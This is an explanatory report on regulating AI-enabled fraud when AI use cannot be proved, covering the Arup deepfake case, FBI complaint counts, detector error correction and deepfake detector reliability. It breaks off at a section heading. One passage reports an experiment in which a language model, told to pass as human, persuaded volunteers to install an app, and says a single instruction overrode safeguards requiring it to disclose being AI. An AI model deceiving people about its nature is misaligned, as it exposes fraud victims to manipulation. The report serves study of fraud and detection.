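# Regulating AI-enabled fraud when the use of AI cannot be proved

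## What it means to say that AI was used in a fraud

AI-enabled fraud is fraud in which the offender uses artificial intelligence to help deceive the victim, such as by imitating a relative's voice on the telephone or an executive's face in a video call. Impersonation, false invoices and invented emergencies are much older than the technology, but generative AI, meaning software that produces text, sound or images on request, has made good imitations easier to make. Lawmakers and regulators have responded with rules and proposals that apply only where AI played a part. These include warning signs for banks to look for, duties to label AI-made content, longer sentences, and liability for the companies that make the tools. Other rules cover the same frauds without mentioning AI. Banks in the United Kingdom, for example, must repay many deceived customers whatever method the fraudster used.

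Rules that apply only when AI was used require somebody to show that it was, and often nobody can. Even in the best-known case, there is less public evidence of AI use than one might expect.

### The Arup call

In mid-January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video conference where the finance chief and several other colleagues seemed to be present. Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts. The fraud was discovered when the employee checked with head office, Fortune (2024) reported.

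Police announced in early February that everyone on the call except the employee was a deepfake, a realistic but false image, video or recording made with AI. The check with head office had established that the finance chief gave no such order and the call was therefore an impersonation, but it could not establish how the impostors had produced the face and the voice. The police published their conclusions about this but little of their reasoning. They told reporters that the fraudsters had pre-recorded the videos using material from YouTube and that nobody on screen had any exchange with the employee, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). This fits the employee's recollection, reported by the local newspaper The Standard, that the supposed finance chief spent most of the meeting giving instructions and then ended it in a hurry.

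Baron Chan, the officer presenting the case, stated the AI finding as a belief. The public broadcaster RTHK (2024) quoted him as saying "I believe" the fraudster had downloaded videos and then used AI to add fake voices, and The Guardian's *Company worker in Hong Kong pays out £20m* (2024) described him as speculating. The official wording had hardly changed by June 2024, when the security secretary said in *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written reply to a legislator, that police "believed" the video came from downloaded public clips and voices. Kathleen Magramo reported for CNN in *British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim* that Arup had by then confirmed that "fake voices and images were used", but gave no details because the investigation was still open.

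The police are very probably right, because it would be hard to edit old footage by ordinary means so that several familiar colleagues appeared to take part in a meeting about payments they had never discussed. Still, Arup's wording would also fit a good mimic speaking over real pictures, and the published accounts differ on how much of the call AI generated. Harvey Kong's *'Everyone looked real'*, in the South China Morning Post, describes digitally recreated participants. In Chan's account to RTHK, the pictures may have been largely genuine and only the sound synthetic. That would make it mainly a case of voice cloning, which means generating speech that sounds like a particular person from a sample of their voice.

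A cloned voice over a real picture counts as a deepfake under some definitions but not others. The Hong Kong reply defines the term by falsified images, which would exclude a cloned voice. The US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, FinCEN (2024), includes false audio and text.

Neither the police nor Arup named the software in these statements, and nobody named a culprit. The police had made no arrests when they announced the case, and it was still under investigation in June.

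### Three questions

It is fairly clear that the fraudsters in the Arup case used AI, but it is not publicly known which system they used or who they were. This report uses a separate term for establishing each of these facts. AI attribution means establishing that AI made or helped to make a given message, voice, image or video. Tool attribution means establishing which company's system or which model made it. Offender identification means establishing which person committed the fraud, with or without AI. The evidence for each tends to come from different places. Traces in a recording may point to AI, a company's records may point to its product, and bank accounts, phones and witnesses point to people.

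A case in New York is close to the reverse of Arup. In November 2026, federal prosecutors announced charges against three men whom police had arrested in Spain and the UK between June and September. The men allegedly posed as chief executives and lawyers to make companies wire money, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the sum at $129 million. The charges are unproven and extradition is pending, but offender identification is far along. Tool attribution has not begun, at least in public. The blog Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) points out that prosecutors named no tool. Instead of "artificial intelligence", they used "super intelligence", which describes no particular kind of system.

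The prosecution may never need to be more exact about the use of AI. Each man faces seven counts, covering wire fraud, aggravated identity theft, money laundering and conspiracy, and none of them requires proof that AI was used. A jury that doubted whether the voices were synthetic could still convict if it was sure that the defendants had somehow impersonated the executives and taken the money.

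Tool attribution can also succeed where offender identification fails. Suppose a cloned voice carries a watermark, a hidden signal that the generator put into the sound so that software can recognise it later. The provider (the company that develops an AI system or offers it to users) could then confirm that its product made the voice, but find only a false name on the account. Tool attribution cannot succeed without AI attribution, since showing which AI system made a recording also shows that AI made it.

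Identifying the tool is least useful when it is an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model's parameters and run it without the developer seeing its use. An investigator may learn which model was used and still have no customer list to consult. FinCEN had a related concern that users could modify the code of open-source tools, perhaps removing the controls.

It is often hard to establish whether AI was used at all. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* described a loss of $36.3 million, more than Arup's reported loss, after fraudsters impersonated a company chairman on WhatsApp and invented an acquisition. A fraud like that can be carried out with text messages alone, and either a chatbot or a person could write them. The victim sees the same words either way. Detection software is much less reliable outside the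 laboratory, and it has little to work with in a few short texts.

### When a person and a machine both made it

Many frauds also cannot be attributed to AI with a simple yes or no. In the New York case, the defendants allegedly used AI to mimic the voices, and sometimes the faces, of chief executives. But one of them played the lawyers himself and had a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", according to prosecutors cited in ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). A victim might hear an AI-generated boss and then a person posing as a lawyer in the same fraud.

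AI and human deception can also be mixed within a single impersonation. Frank on Fraud's *A Deepfake Exit Interview Unraveled Massive Insider Fraud*, a blog post about charges against three employees of Telekom Malaysia, describes an impostor whom the bosses recruited to take the place of a long-departed worker in a human resources interview. He read from a script while software swapped the absent man's face onto his own, and only the face was synthetic. The post names only a likely face-swapping program, so this is another case in which the suspects are named but the tool is not firmly identified.

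A message can be written partly by a person and partly by AI, and no percentage of words marks the point at which it becomes "made by AI". For example, a fraudster might write a request for urgent payment in Portuguese and have a chatbot translate it into English. The chatbot chooses every word that the victim reads but contributes nothing to the plan, the pretext or the sum. Another fraudster might write in poor English and ask a chatbot to correct it, which changes perhaps one word in ten. A third might start from a chatbot's draft and retype it with a few changes.

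Whether AI was used in a fraud depends on how a rule defines use, and both obvious definitions have problems. If any help from AI is enough, using a grammar corrector counts, and most written fraud will soon qualify. Frank on Fraud already claims that almost all fraud and scams use some form of AI. One indictment is poor evidence for that, but if the claim became true, the use of AI would no longer distinguish one fraud from another. If AI must instead have produced the content itself, a fraudster can avoid the rule by rewriting a paragraph.

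### Where the rules act

A fraud of this kind can be divided into four steps: contact, persuasion, payment, and moving the money away. The New York allegations include all four.

| Step | What the New York prosecutors allege | Kinds of rule that act here |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | An email, supposedly from the chief executive, asks for help with a confidential deal | Duties on phone companies and online platforms |
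| Persuasion | A call with an imitated voice and sometimes face, then a fake lawyer | Labels and disclosure for AI-made content; liability for AI companies |
| Payment | The employee wires money to accounts around the world | Duties on banks to stop or repay payments |
| Moving the money away | The group converts the money to cryptocurrency and shares it out | Warning signs and reports of suspicious activity |

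Criminal offences and longer sentences apply after the fraud and cover every step of it, if the police have somebody to charge. Records kept by AI companies are also useful mostly after the fraud, as evidence about the persuasion step.

Assigning AI to one step of a fraud is only approximate, because it can be used in several. FinCEN found that criminals had opened bank accounts with identity documents that banks suspected were AI-generated, and had used the accounts to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds. In such a case, the victim may never encounter anything made with AI. A caller could persuade someone to transfer money without using AI, even though the account receiving the money was opened with an AI-generated driver's licence.

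The steps also differ in the evidence they leave. A bank transfer creates a record at both ends, while a video call leaves a recording only if someone makes one. Arup's employee could point to 15 transactions and five accounts, but had to rely on memory for what had appeared on the screen unless somebody had saved the call. Regulators can therefore count on having evidence in every case if a rule starts from the payment, but often not if it starts from the synthetic voice.

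### How much proof is enough

How much a lack of evidence matters depends on the standard of proof, which is how sure someone must be before a rule applies. The lowest relevant standard is suspicion. A US bank does not have to prove anything to file a suspicious activity report, which tells the Treasury about a possible crime. FinCEN's alert concerns the "suspected use" of deepfakes, and it cautions banks that no single warning sign necessarily indicates wrongdoing.

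A civil claim, such as a victim's lawsuit against a company, normally requires proof on the balance of probabilities (called a preponderance of the evidence in the United States), which means the judge or jury must find the fact more likely than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026), a far higher standard that courts do not express as a number.

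The standard of proof applies to each fact that the rule makes essential. In the Arup case, a police officer's belief that the voices on the call were synthetic would be ample for a bank's report. Together with the employee's testimony and the firm's own statement, it would probably also be enough for a civil claim that depended only on whether AI was involved. In a criminal trial where AI use raised the sentence, the defence would ask whether the pictures came from real meetings, whether a person could have imitated the voices, and what tests anyone had run. The police may have answers, but they have not published them.

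Tool attribution is harder to prove than AI attribution under any standard. Suppose a court thinks it 80% likely that AI made a voice and, if AI did, 60% likely that it was a certain company's system. The chance that the company's system made the voice is then 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. On the balance of probabilities, a claimant who needs to prove only that AI was used would succeed, but a claimant suing that company would fail on the same evidence.

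Where no rule depends on whether AI was used, the police have little reason to find out. In July 2026 a Hong Kong legislator asked how many blackmail cases since the start of 2025 had involved deepfakes. In the government's written answer, *LCQ11*, officials gave a total of 2,143 blackmail cases up to May 2026 but no figure for AI, because AI is only one of the tools a blackmailer can use and the police keep no such breakdown. The maximum sentence for blackmail is 14 years whether or not AI is used. The same force has kept separate figures for deepfake fraud since 2023 and had recorded three cases by the end of May 2024, including Arup's. Such a count includes only cases in which somebody noticed or suspected the use of AI, and the same limit applies to the FBI's first national figures.

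## The FBI's first count of AI-related fraud

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes complaints about online crime from the public through a website. It received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026. For the first time, the FBI also counted the complaints related to AI. There were 22,364 of these (about 2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (about 4.3% of all losses).

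The shares vary a good deal by type of crime:

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Share of all complaints of this type | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | 1.2% | $19 million | 0.9% |
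| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893 million | 4.3% |

Most of the AI-related losses, $632 million, came from investment fraud, which cost victims $8.65 billion in total. A case like Arup's would count as business email compromise, in which fraudsters trick a company into sending money by posing as a boss or supplier. Only 135 complaints in that category were AI-related, and a single American loss the size of Arup's ($25.6 million) would have nearly doubled the category's AI-related losses.

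The breakdown is also incomplete. IC3 gives each complaint only one crime type, but the AI-related complaints in its full list of types add up to 13,496, which leaves almost 8,900 without a type. The list for all complaints has a similar gap. Two tables also give different counts of AI-related complaints involving cryptocurrency, 7,623 and 8,712. These discrepancies matter less than what the "AI-related" label means.

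### What the label records

The trade outlet SecureWorld (2026) reported the $893 million as losses to AI-enabled fraud and called the figure "a floor, not a ceiling". But the FBI uses a looser definition, which counts a complaint as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". IC3's analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and can apply labels themselves, but the definition still depends on what somebody reported and doesn't require anyone to examine a recording or trace an account.

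Like Hong Kong's count of deepfake fraud, the label therefore misses AI that nobody noticed or that victims noticed but saw no reason to mention. The FBI argues that many victims of investment fraud must not realise how far AI was involved, because total losses exceeded $8 billion and AI-related losses were only $632 million. This does not follow, since the same gap would appear if most investment fraudsters used no AI. The conclusion may well be right, but it needs other evidence.

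Among complaints from people aged 60 and over, 1.6% are AI-related, compared with 2.4% for everyone else. Fraudsters may use AI less often against older people, or older victims may be less likely to notice it or think to mention it.

The definition also covers complaints about frauds that did not use AI. If a fake investment site promises high returns from an "AI trading" program, a victim who describes the site to the FBI will mention AI, and the complaint will meet the definition even if the fraudsters had nothing more advanced than a website and a telephone. A complaint will also meet the definition if the person filing it wrongly guessed that a caller's voice was synthetic, or mentions having asked a chatbot whether the offer was a scam.

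The FBI's published tables don't show how common such complaints are. About 71% of the AI-related losses came from investment fraud, and at least 74% involved cryptocurrency. These figures are roughly what one would expect if many victims had fallen for trading programs that didn't exist, but also if fraudsters were advertising cryptocurrency schemes with deepfakes of celebrities, which the FBI describes as a common method. The true total is at least $893 million only if the losses missed are larger than the losses wrongly included. This is probably true, based on other research, if any help from AI counts as AI use. It is much less clear if AI must have produced the voice, face or text that persuaded the victim.

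Some estimates build on the FBI figure without correcting for complaints whose AI label is wrong or missing. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) puts the true cost of AI-enabled crime at $6.3 billion by multiplying the FBI's $893 million by 7.1. The multiplier comes from a 2017 government survey in which only about 14% of financial fraud victims reported to law enforcement (1 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 7.1). It corrects for victims who never complain, assuming that they lose as much on average as those who do. If half the labelled losses had nothing to do with AI, half of the $6.3 billion would be wrong as well.

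The multiplier may also be too high for dollar losses. Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026), based on a survey of more than 5,100 US adults, estimates a national loss less than four times the FBI's $17.7 billion figure for online fraud. In more than half of the scams respondents described, the victim lost $500 or less, and people may rarely report losses that small to the FBI. A survey like this reaches victims who never file a complaint, but if it asked them about AI, they could report only what they had noticed.

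### Counting without asking the victim

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach and examines the messages themselves. The researchers worked with the email security company Barracuda to analyze hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that its systems caught between February 2022 and April 2025. They used three detectors, which are programs that estimate whether AI made a piece of content. Based on their most precise detector, AI had written at least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise messages by April 2025.

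Nobody knows for certain whether a person or an AI wrote a given criminal email. The researchers partly got around this by assuming that people wrote practically all such emails before the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They could then count any earlier email that a detector flagged as a mistake, which gave them the false positive rate (the share of human-written emails wrongly flagged as AI-written). To measure how often the detectors caught AI text, they generated emails with a variety of language models, the type of software behind ChatGPT. This measurement is less reliable because fraudsters may use other models or edit the output.

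If 14% also held for the frauds that companies reported to the FBI, AI would have written the emails in about 3,500 of the 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, instead of the 135 labelled as AI-related. The comparison is rough because the 14% comes from emails that a filter stopped, mostly addressed to people in countries where English is widely spoken, while the complaints mostly describe attempts that got through, some by telephone or video call. A 26-fold gap is hard to explain by those differences alone. A more likely explanation is that a finance clerk fooled by a well-written email has no reason to mention AI.

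The 51% figure is also a share of emails rather than of spammers. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes senders using AI to produce many reworded versions of one message, apparently to see which would get past filters. One spammer who sends a thousand variants adds a thousand to the count of AI emails. The share of spammers who use AI could therefore be well below 51%, or above it if many use AI only occasionally.

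Researchers can also ask the people who carry out the frauds whether they use AI. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines romance-baiting, in which a fraudster builds a friendship or romance by text message over several weeks, then steers the victim to a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal groups run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, often with trafficked workers. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The interviewers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work.

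Workers had the chatbot polish rough drafts, translate messages into languages such as Arabic and Portuguese, and draft replies from the victim's side of the conversation. They also routinely used face-swapping software on short "verification" video calls. The researchers call a practice routine if it appears in at least 75% of the accounts. They received no reports of AI running a whole scam, or even the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to the models.

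The striking result of 34 out of 34 is not an estimate of how much fraud uses AI. The team found its interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, since nobody can draw a random sample of scam workers. People from the same few compounds would tend to describe the same practices, and smaller operations elsewhere may work differently.

Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the FBI's figures. The FBI says that criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use forced labour are largely responsible for cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. If most of those groups work as the insiders described, AI played some part in most of those losses, and the FBI's figure of $632 million for all AI-related investment fraud is several times too low. But most of that AI use would be translation and polishing, so much of the $7.2 billion might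 not count under a rule that requires AI to have produced the deception.

Gressel and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps to explain why victims would not know they were dealing with an AI. They told 22 volunteers that they would spend a week texting two people, but one was a language model instructed to pass as human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% complied with the AI's request against 18% with the human's. The volunteers also scored the AI higher on standard questionnaires about trust. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better. A single line of instructions overrode the AI companies' safeguards, which should have made the models disclose that they were AI, so a suspicious victim who asked "are you a bot?" could have received a confident denial.

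### Correcting for an imperfect detector

It might seem that a good enough detector would settle how much fraud uses AI. But the share of messages that a detector flags is not the share that AI wrote, and the gap between them can be large. Call the true share *p*. The detector's true positive rate, *T*, is the share of AI-made items that it flags, and its false positive rate is *F*. The flagged messages then come from two groups:

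- AI-made messages that the detector catches, which are *p* × *T* of the total.
- Human-written messages that it flags by mistake, which are (1 − *p*) × *F* of the total.

The flagged share is the sum of these, *pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to *F* + *p*(*T* − *F*). Subtracting *F* and dividing by (*T* − *F*) gives:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

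Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose a detector flags 20% of messages and has a false positive rate of 10%. If its true positive rate is 80%, the true share is 10/70, or about 14%. In 1,000 messages, about 143 are AI-made. The detector catches 114 of them and wrongly flags 86 of the other 857, for a total of 200 flags. If the true positive rate is only 60%, the true share is 10/50, or 20%. The detector then catches 120 of 200 AI-made messages and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800, which also gives 200 flags.

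The detector produces 200 flags in both cases, so the flags alone cannot show which case is real. Errors in the false positive rate can distort the estimate even more. With a true positive rate of 80%, a false positive rate of 15% instead of 10% would mean that under 8% of messages were AI-made, not 14%, and a rate of 20% would mean that none were. Above 20%, the formula gives a negative answer. Ausvet, which offers an online calculator for the formula, treats this as a sign that the assumed error rates are wrong. If the true and false positive rates are equal, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate, which is correct because such a detector flags human and AI text equally often.

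Hao and colleagues could say "at least" because of how the formula behaves when the false positive rate is close to zero. The true share is then approximately the flagged share divided by the true positive rate, so it cannot be smaller than the flagged share. This assumes that the false positive rate has stayed where it was in 2022. It would have risen if, for example, people had since begun to write more like chatbots. Error rates measured on one collection of text often don't apply to another.

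The FBI's label works like a detector that relies on victims' impressions, and it flags 2.2% of complaints. Suppose that victims mention AI in 10% of the cases that involved it and never mention it otherwise. The true share is then about 22%. But if 2% of the complaints without AI also mention it, because of trading programs and wrong guesses, the true share is only about 2.7%. Either pair of rates could be right, and nobody has measured the actual rates.

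### Judging a rule by the count

This makes it hard to know whether a rule aimed specifically at AI works. Comparing the number of AI-related frauds counted before and after the rule takes effect would remove some error, because a detector's constant mistakes affect both counts. But the rule is likely to change the error rates as well as the number of frauds.

Suppose that a country passes such a rule with a publicity campaign, and AI use falls from 20% of frauds to 15%. Victims also become more alert, and the proportion of AI-fraud victims who mention AI in their complaints doubles from 10% to 20%. If 1% of other complaints mention AI both before and after, the share labelled as AI-related rises from 2.8% to almost 3.9%. The official count would rise by more than a third although AI use had fallen by a quarter. If a rule with heavy penalties led fraudsters to hide their use of AI better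 without using it less, the count could fall although the problem had not shrunk.

Total reported losses can be counted without deciding which frauds involved AI, but they are too broad a measure to show reliably whether a rule on AI-enabled fraud worked. They rose from $16.6 billion in 2024 to $20.9 billion in 2025, an increase almost five times as large as all the losses labelled AI-related. If a rule had prevented every one of the labelled frauds, and the offenders had not switched methods, losses would still have risen by about 20% instead of 26%, and it would be hard to credit the difference to the rule. If AI's true share is much larger than the FBI's figure, a successful rule might noticeably affect the total, but its effect would be hard to separate from those of other changes that year.

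A better but expensive method would be to investigate a random sample of complaints, some with the AI label and some without, far enough to establish whether AI was involved. The FBI could then estimate both error rates and use the formula to correct the full count. Some cases would stay unresolved because no recording or message survives, but even a wide range would be more useful than the present single number. Without such an estimate, a legislature can count the prosecutions or bank reports that its rule produces, but it has no good way to tell whether fewer people are being deceived with AI.

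## How reliably AI-made text, voices and images can be identified

An investigator trying to establish which complaints in a random sample involved AI would often have little evidence except the message, voice or picture itself. Some generators add a watermark and some companies keep copies of what their systems produce, but a fraudster can choose a tool whose maker does neither. The investigator must then rely on a detector, a forensic expert or what the victim noticed.

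### Scores, thresholds and AUC

Developers make most detectors by training a program on many items labelled genuine or AI-made. The program measures features of a new item and combines them into a score, usually between 0 (genuine) and 1 (AI-made). The useful features differ between text, voices and images.

Signs of AI use in a picture include blurred edges around a swapped face and regular patterns that a generator leaves in the fine detail. A video detector can also use changes between frames, such as flicker, odd blinking or the absence of the slight colour changes that a pulse causes in real skin. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, point out that newer generators imitate or avoid many of these cues, and that compression can destroy the rest. Many recent detectors therefore start from large models that developers trained on ordinary pictures for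 other purposes. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, describe a detector from their own company, BitMind, that averages the outputs of four such models. For a video, it samples about 16 frames, scores them in groups and gives most weight to the groups with the clearest scores.

Speech detectors can use qualities a listener might notice, the strength of different sound frequencies, or features a neural network learns in training. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) compares all three approaches. The signs in text are subtler. In *SoK*, a review of research on AI-written phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money), Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention two signs, which are fewer spelling and grammar mistakes and less punctuation.

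A detector flags items that score above a threshold, which somebody has to choose. Suppose it gives three fake pictures scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, and two genuine ones 0.35 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches one fake and flags neither genuine picture. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 catches all three fakes but also flags one genuine picture.

Researchers often compare detectors by AUC ("area under the curve"), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. In the example, the fake scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a fake and a genuine picture, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

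A detector score of 0.65 does not generally mean a 65% chance that the item is fake. In one of BitMind's tests, about 87% of the items scoring around 0.65 were fake, and in others the scores overstated the chance that an item was fake. An expert witness who presented a raw score as a probability would mislead the court.

### Images and video in circulation

Many detectors have an AUC close to 1 on the collections that researchers traditionally use for testing. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on deepfakes that were circulating in 2024. Its 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images came from social media and from users of a detection platform, and covered 88 websites and 52 languages. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Guessing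 gives an AUC of 0.5, so a detector whose AUC falls by half from near 1 is little better than guessing.

Commercial detectors did better, but none were as accurate as human forensic analysts. The best had an AUC of 0.90 for images and 0.79 for video. The collection is probably harder than average to classify, since people tend to send an item to a detection platform when they can't tell whether it is AI-made.

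AUC can also make a product look more useful than it is. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, ran 36 detectors on 100 images that they had picked to be difficult, 79 fake and 21 genuine. All the detectors used a threshold of 0.5. These are the results for the five commercial products:

| Product | AUC | Fakes caught | Genuine images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
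| Neural Defend | 0.98 | 77 of 78 (no verdict on one) | 3 of 21 |
| TruthScan | 0.92 | 28 of 79 | 0 of 21 |
| Hive | 0.90 | 24 of 79 | 0 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | 0.89 | 66 of 79 | 2 of 21 |
| Sightengine | 0.70 | 20 of 79 | 0 of 21 |

TruthScan has a higher AUC than Reality Defender but caught fewer than half as many fakes. It scored most fakes higher than the genuine images, but still below the 0.5 threshold. A customer could lower the threshold, but choosing a good one requires a collection of known fakes and known genuine images similar to those the customer receives, which few banks or police forces have.

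The zeros in the last column are also weak evidence, because the test included only 21 genuine images. A detector that wrongly flagged one genuine image in ten would still get all 21 right about 11% of the time (0.9²¹ ≈ 0.11). The test therefore can't show whether any of these products has a false positive rate low enough to support an accusation.

Seven of the other detectors were general-purpose AI models that can examine pictures, and their results varied widely. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 28 fakes without a false alarm, the same result as TruthScan. GLM-5.2 caught about 90% of the fakes but also flagged every genuine image, so a flag from it was no evidence that an image was fake. A victim who asks a chatbot whether a picture is real may not know how reliable its answer is.

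Deshmukh and colleagues found photographs with small AI edits the hardest to detect, because most of the picture is genuine and pulls the score down. BitMind's image detector similarly caught only 41% to 53% of fakes made with four tools that replace part of a picture, at a threshold of 0.5, although the AUC for each tool was at least 0.98. Work that mixes human and machine content is therefore hard to detect as well as hard to define.

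Ordinary social media effects cause further errors. In *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a collection, DeepFake-MIX, from the output of 26 generation tools and clips from platforms such as TikTok and YouTube. All eight detectors they ran on the social media clips did worse than on their usual benchmarks, and one fell from 99% accuracy to 69%. In a separate test, laying a semi-transparent logo or text over the picture cut another detector's accuracy from 99% to 66%.

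Detectors retrained on DeepFake-MIX generally did well on the social media clips, which suggests that outdated training data caused much of their earlier failure.

Traditional benchmarks may not measure skill at spotting fakes. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) took general-purpose models not trained to find deepfakes and added only a simple weighted sum of their internal features. On a video benchmark this reached an AUC of 0.885, against 0.898 for the best specialised detector, and beat eight of the top ten. On an image benchmark it reached 0.797 against 0.83.

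Pagon and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks mostly test a general understanding of video or images. They may be right, but general-purpose models may instead have learned to detect real traces of AI generation, which would mean the benchmarks are just easy. Either way, averages like these hide large differences between generators. For video, the AUC ranged from 1.00 on the generator that supplied the training fakes to 0.63 on another, Wan. A victim's case involves one generator, and the investigator usually doesn't know which.

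### Voices on the telephone

Voice fraud often happens in live conversation over a poor connection, which is where speech detectors do worst. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz, 2025) reanalysed tests of a leading detector on nine collections of genuine speech and more than 160 sets of synthetic speech from 2019 to 2024. It used the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags among genuine recordings. This rate was fairly low for synthetic voices from 2019 to 2022 but rose sharply for those from 2024. It rose most for speech from online meetings, interviews and social media, and least for people reading aloud.

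A 2021 contest had shown the same weakness. The best system's error rate fell steadily during 42 days of tuning, then jumped above its starting level on day 43, when the organisers switched to new synthetic voices and compression methods.

Berisha and colleagues argue that collecting more data cannot make detectors reliable because there are too many combinations of conditions to cover. Ten microphones, ten kinds of compression, ten speaking styles and ten voice generators make 10,000 combinations, and an eleventh generator adds another 1,000. A fraudster needs only one combination that the training data missed. The argument is strongest if a detector learns little about one combination from the others, which Berisha and colleagues think is true of synthetic speech because the traces that reveal it change from one setting to the next.

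A traditional phone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, so traces of AI outside that range never reach the listener. Compression and noise removal can alter what is left. Berisha and colleagues name compression as one cause of detection failure, but their results do not separate its effect from those of background noise or the way people talk in meetings. Compression can also weaken image detection. In BitMind's tests on a set of face swaps, its detector's AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.855 after ordinary JPEG compression and to 0.799 when the testers shrank the pictures to 128 pixels.

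Short recordings also make detection harder, but a few seconds can be enough in good conditions. Pagon and colleagues cut or padded every speech clip to four seconds, and on an older benchmark their simple method had an equal error rate of 4.8%, close to the 4.0% of the best specialised system. On newer English voices from 84 generators, it flagged 89% of clips on average, but only 39% of those from one generator. That collection contained no genuine speech, so the test could not measure the false positive rate.

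### How much of the overlap is unavoidable

Berisha and colleagues also argue that detectors would make some errors even with unlimited training data, because some genuine and synthetic recordings become impossible to tell apart as synthetic speech improves and real channels add noise.

A detector divides recordings into those it flags and those it doesn't. Its true positive rate is the share of synthetic recordings it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of genuine recordings it flags. The first rate can exceed the second by at most *D*, the largest gap between the two shares that any way of dividing the recordings could produce. If *D* is 0.6, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 61% of the fakes, however well it is trained.

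The limit is real, but *D* can vary for the same voice generator. Small differences add up over time, so *D* is normally larger for a minute of speech than for two seconds. It is also larger for a clean recording than for the same words over a bad line. An investigator with the original file can therefore do better than software analysing the call. The argument also does not establish how large *D* is today. The error rates of a detector that had not been trained on the 2024 voices could have risen because those voices left no traces, or because they left new traces that the detector had not yet learned.

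Continual retraining is the best test of how many detection errors occur because detectors are outdated. BitMind runs a contest that pays some participants to make fakes that current detectors miss and others to build better detectors, and it bases its products on the winning entries. Miyachi and Uys tested three successive versions on the same images and videos from recent generators. Between November 2025 and April 2026, the AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. The later versions had trained on other material from some of the same generators, so the test measured how well updating works, not how well a detector identifies fakes from generators absent from its training data.

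The April versions also caught 92% of the images and 80% of the videos that participants made in late June and early July. Again, the test included no genuine material. On the circulating fakes from Deepfake-Eval-2024, the AUC was 0.915 for images and 0.822 for video. When Miyachi and Uys set the threshold so that only 1% of genuine items were flagged, the detectors caught 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos. The company was testing its own product, but it had little reason to publish figures this low unless they were accurate.

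At the strict threshold, the detector flags 24% of fake videos and 1% of genuine ones. A flag is therefore strong evidence, since it is about 24 times as likely for a fake video as for a genuine one. The absence of a flag is almost no evidence, since 76% of the fakes and 99% of the genuine videos go unflagged. A prosecutor using such a detector would sometimes get strong evidence from it but would usually get none. The factor of 24 is rough, because 1% of the 429 genuine videos in the test is about four videos.

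These results suggest that many detection failures are temporary and that regular retraining can repair them. But BitMind's tests cover only images and video, so they do not settle the claim about unavoidable overlap, which concerns speech. Fraudsters can also alter their fakes to evade detectors. When researchers added small changes designed to fool detectors, the AUC of BitMind's image detector fell from 0.969 to 0.695 at the strongest setting.

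### What listeners and viewers notice

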